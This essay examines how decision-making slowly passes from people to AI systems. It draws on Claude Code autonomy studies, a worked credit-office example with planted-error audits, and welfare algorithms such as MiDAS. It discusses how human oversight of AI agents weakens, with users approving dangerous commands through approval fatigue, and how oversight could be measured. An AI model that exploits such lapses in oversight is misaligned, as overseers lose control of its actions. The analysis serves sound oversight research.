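Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values or accepted a judgement they later regretted, but above average when people had apparently come to believe something false. A company that relied on ratings would therefore detect regret but miss false beliefs that users never noticed.

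The study is about individuals, and it doesn't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. An official who approved every recommendation from a reliable AI system might not appear in its figures, even if nobody in her department could do the work any more.

### Who decides when people work with agents

Anthropic has come closer to counting decisions in its studies of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to build it.

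Combining the planning and execution shares into one figure would be misleading, because the result would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions, people would make 9 of the 20, or 45 per cent. If the classifier split the same execution work into 90 smaller decisions, people would make 25 of the 100. The figure would fall by almost half even though people had the same influence. The study also left out sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial part of the total and presumably involve the most delegation.

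Switching products can increase delegation even when the task stays the same. In its June report on the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products and a single request in Claude Code. Someone who switches products for convenience may therefore hand over a dozen small choices without deciding to.

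People also check agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were watching and stepping in when needed, rather than giving up oversight. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

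In a wider sample of agents built on Claude, 73 per cent of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring about accidents but less informative about slow delegation, because a person can be involved in an action without influencing it. They also leave out any review within customers' own systems, which Anthropic can't see.

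### A credit office with two possible explanations

A hypothetical credit office shows why records of approval aren't enough. Its staff have 200 hours a month to review an AI system's recommendations on loan applications. At first they review 1,000 recommendations a month, spending 12 minutes on each and changing 20 per cent. Two years later the same staff review 5,000 a month, spending 2.4 minutes on each and changing 1 per cent.

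The system may have become so good that there is little left to correct. Or it may be as unreliable as before, and the staff have stopped reading:

| | At first | Later, if the system improved | Later, if staff stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Time per case | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Recommendations changed | 200 | 50 | 50 |
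| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 0 | 950 |

The office's logs contain only the first three rows, which are identical in both later cases. If staff never change a correct recommendation, the share of recommendations they change equals the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. The logs give the product, 1 per cent, but not the two factors separately.

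Planting errors can supply the missing number. Suppose a manager adds 100 wrong recommendations to the month's cases and makes sure that none takes effect. If staff catch 40, they are catching about 40 per cent of errors. The system's real error rate is then about 2.5 per cent (1 ÷ 0.4), so it makes about 125 mistakes a month and staff miss 75 of them. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 50 per cent, but that range still rules out both extremes in the table. Reviewing the planted cases takes four hours. The result is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

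The office could also have staff decide some cases without seeing the recommendation. If the system had improved, they would disagree with it on about 1 case in 100, and if it hadn't, on about 20 in 100. This shows whether staff can still do the job, but it takes far more time. At 30 minutes a case, 100 blind decisions would take 50 hours, a quarter of the staff's time, and leave under two minutes for each of the remaining applications. A disagreement also doesn't show who was right. The bank could wait to see which borrowers repaid, but it would never find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

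*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar combination of evidence, including how long approval takes, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted mistakes. If approval is only a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the bank claims in its policy.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind on people who supervise Claude Code. Users approved 97 per cent of its requests for permission, which could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that users were clicking without reading. In the test, a research company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers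 weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences, but the decline within a session is consistent with the "approval fatigue" Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for most individual users and small teams, in place of human approval. This was probably the safer choice, since the checker caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. But it also means that Anthropic reduced human oversight as a result of measuring it well.

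### Algorithms in American welfare offices

Public offices have delegated decisions to algorithms for years, mostly to programs much simpler than today's AI agents. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reconstructs the history of six systems used by American states and counties, and examines whether each mainly supported people or controlled them and how that balance changed over time.

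The most important factor was who bore the consequences of the system's mistakes. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. If the model picks someone who would not have become homeless, the county spends money unnecessarily. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It falsely accused tens of thousands of people, who then had to prove their innocence.

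Dedyaev thinks such systems drift towards control because the results of control are easier to count. Before the next budget, an agency can report how much fraud it found and how much money it saved, but it can't easily show how many crises it prevented. Measures of delegation to AI could have the same problem. If a ministry counts the staff hours that AI saves but not the influence that people lose, every handover will look like a success in its statistics.

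Michigan switched MiDAS on with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement, and even then the system didn't become supportive. Reversal was hard partly because rules written into software are less flexible than caseworkers, who can make an exception for one family without redesigning the program for everyone.

Adding a human reviewer may not help much. Dedyaev cites Green, who surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that such oversight often gives people no meaningful control. It can also make a bad system look legitimate, because somebody has officially approved each result.

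Dedyaev chose his cases to trace how this drift happens, so they don't show how common it is. They do suggest that a measure of delegation would have to trigger action before an office loses its experienced staff, because recovering afterward might take years.

### Where the test of reach fails

Slow delegation meets the first condition of the test of reach, because planted errors, blind decisions and usage data give people something to observe, but it does badly on the other three conditions.

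A manager is responsible for one credit office, but if a thousand lenders each cut their review time a little every year, no single lender is responsible for the overall change. Responsibility is also hard to locate when agents start work without being asked. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they examined could start when an email arrived or a database changed, with nobody involved while the task ran. A person had set each agent up, perhaps months earlier, but nobody chose the particular action.

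There is also no agreed level at which too many decisions have passed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues list "tipping points" beyond which human influence is badly compromised among their open research questions. Nobody knows whether it matters that people make 70 per cent of the planning decisions in Claude Code, or whether 50 per cent would be dangerous.

The people who could act on these measurements usually gain from delegating to AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents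 waiting for a person. A manager who looks at those figures will want to cut human review. Workers may not object either, since in an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work.

So the measures mostly show slow delegation without limiting it. A regulator could do better within a single industry, for example by requiring every lender to catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors and fining those that fall short. That rule would meet all four conditions. But the cheapest way to comply could be to replace the reviewers with a second AI system, much as Anthropic did. Lenders would then make fewer mistakes, but people would have even less influence over who gets a loan. To protect human influence, the rule would have to require people to make the decisions, even where a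 machine makes fewer errors.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to reserve some decisions for people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes this for the most important government decisions, arguing that people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop practising. It accepts that reserving these decisions would make government slower and less efficient.

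In the credit office, the law might require a person to decide every case in which the system recommends a refusal. If the system recommends refusing 1,000 of the 5,000 applications, deciding those at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, and reviewing the other 4,000 would take 160. The office would need 660 staff hours instead of 200. At €40 an hour, the extra 460 hours would cost €18,400 a month, or about €3.70 per application.

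A bank could afford that for a mortgage, though perhaps not for a €50 loan. If staff saw only applications that the system had marked for refusal, they would soon realise it, so the office would also have to send them some marked for approval.

Requiring people to review everything would risk approval fatigue and, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out, reduce the benefit of delegating. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a move towards matching the kind of oversight to the stakes, such as reviewing an agent's plan before it starts or flagging irreversible actions. Some evidence supports reviewing plans. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. A person who changes the plan probably has more influence, and spends less time, than one who approves fifty commands.

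Another option is to require large lenders, insurers and government departments to publish how many decisions involve AI, how long staff spend on each, how often they change the result and how many planted errors they catch. Bader also proposes that organisations record what the AI ranked, filtered or summarised before a person saw the case. These reports would let outsiders compare offices and notice trends across an industry.

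Offices would have a reason to make the figures look good, though. If a regulator judged the credit office by how often staff changed a recommendation, a manager could tell staff to adjust a few interest rates by a hundredth of a percentage point. The share of planted errors that staff catch is harder to fake if an outside auditor plants the errors. But then the auditor needs access to a live system with customers' financial records, and somebody has to make sure no invented applicant gets a real loan.

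Dedyaev's findings point to making institutions pay for their mistakes and giving people a good way to appeal. If the credit office had to compensate everyone it wrongly refused, it would have a financial reason to check refusals properly. Appeals would give applicants some influence over the system, and Dedyaev sees them as the only way to correct such a system from within. But appeals work only if someone in the office can still judge a case without the AI, so a lender that relied on them would have to keep training staff for work they rarely did.

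Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to pay for human participation. That money could cover the credit office's extra €18,400, but tax officials would first have to work out how much of a bank's revenue came from AI, which is the same problem as with the lawyer's contract.

They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. The gain would be small at €3.70 per loan application, but it could become very large if a country applied similar rules to its insurers, hospitals, courts and factories, and AI kept getting cheaper while human labor didn't.
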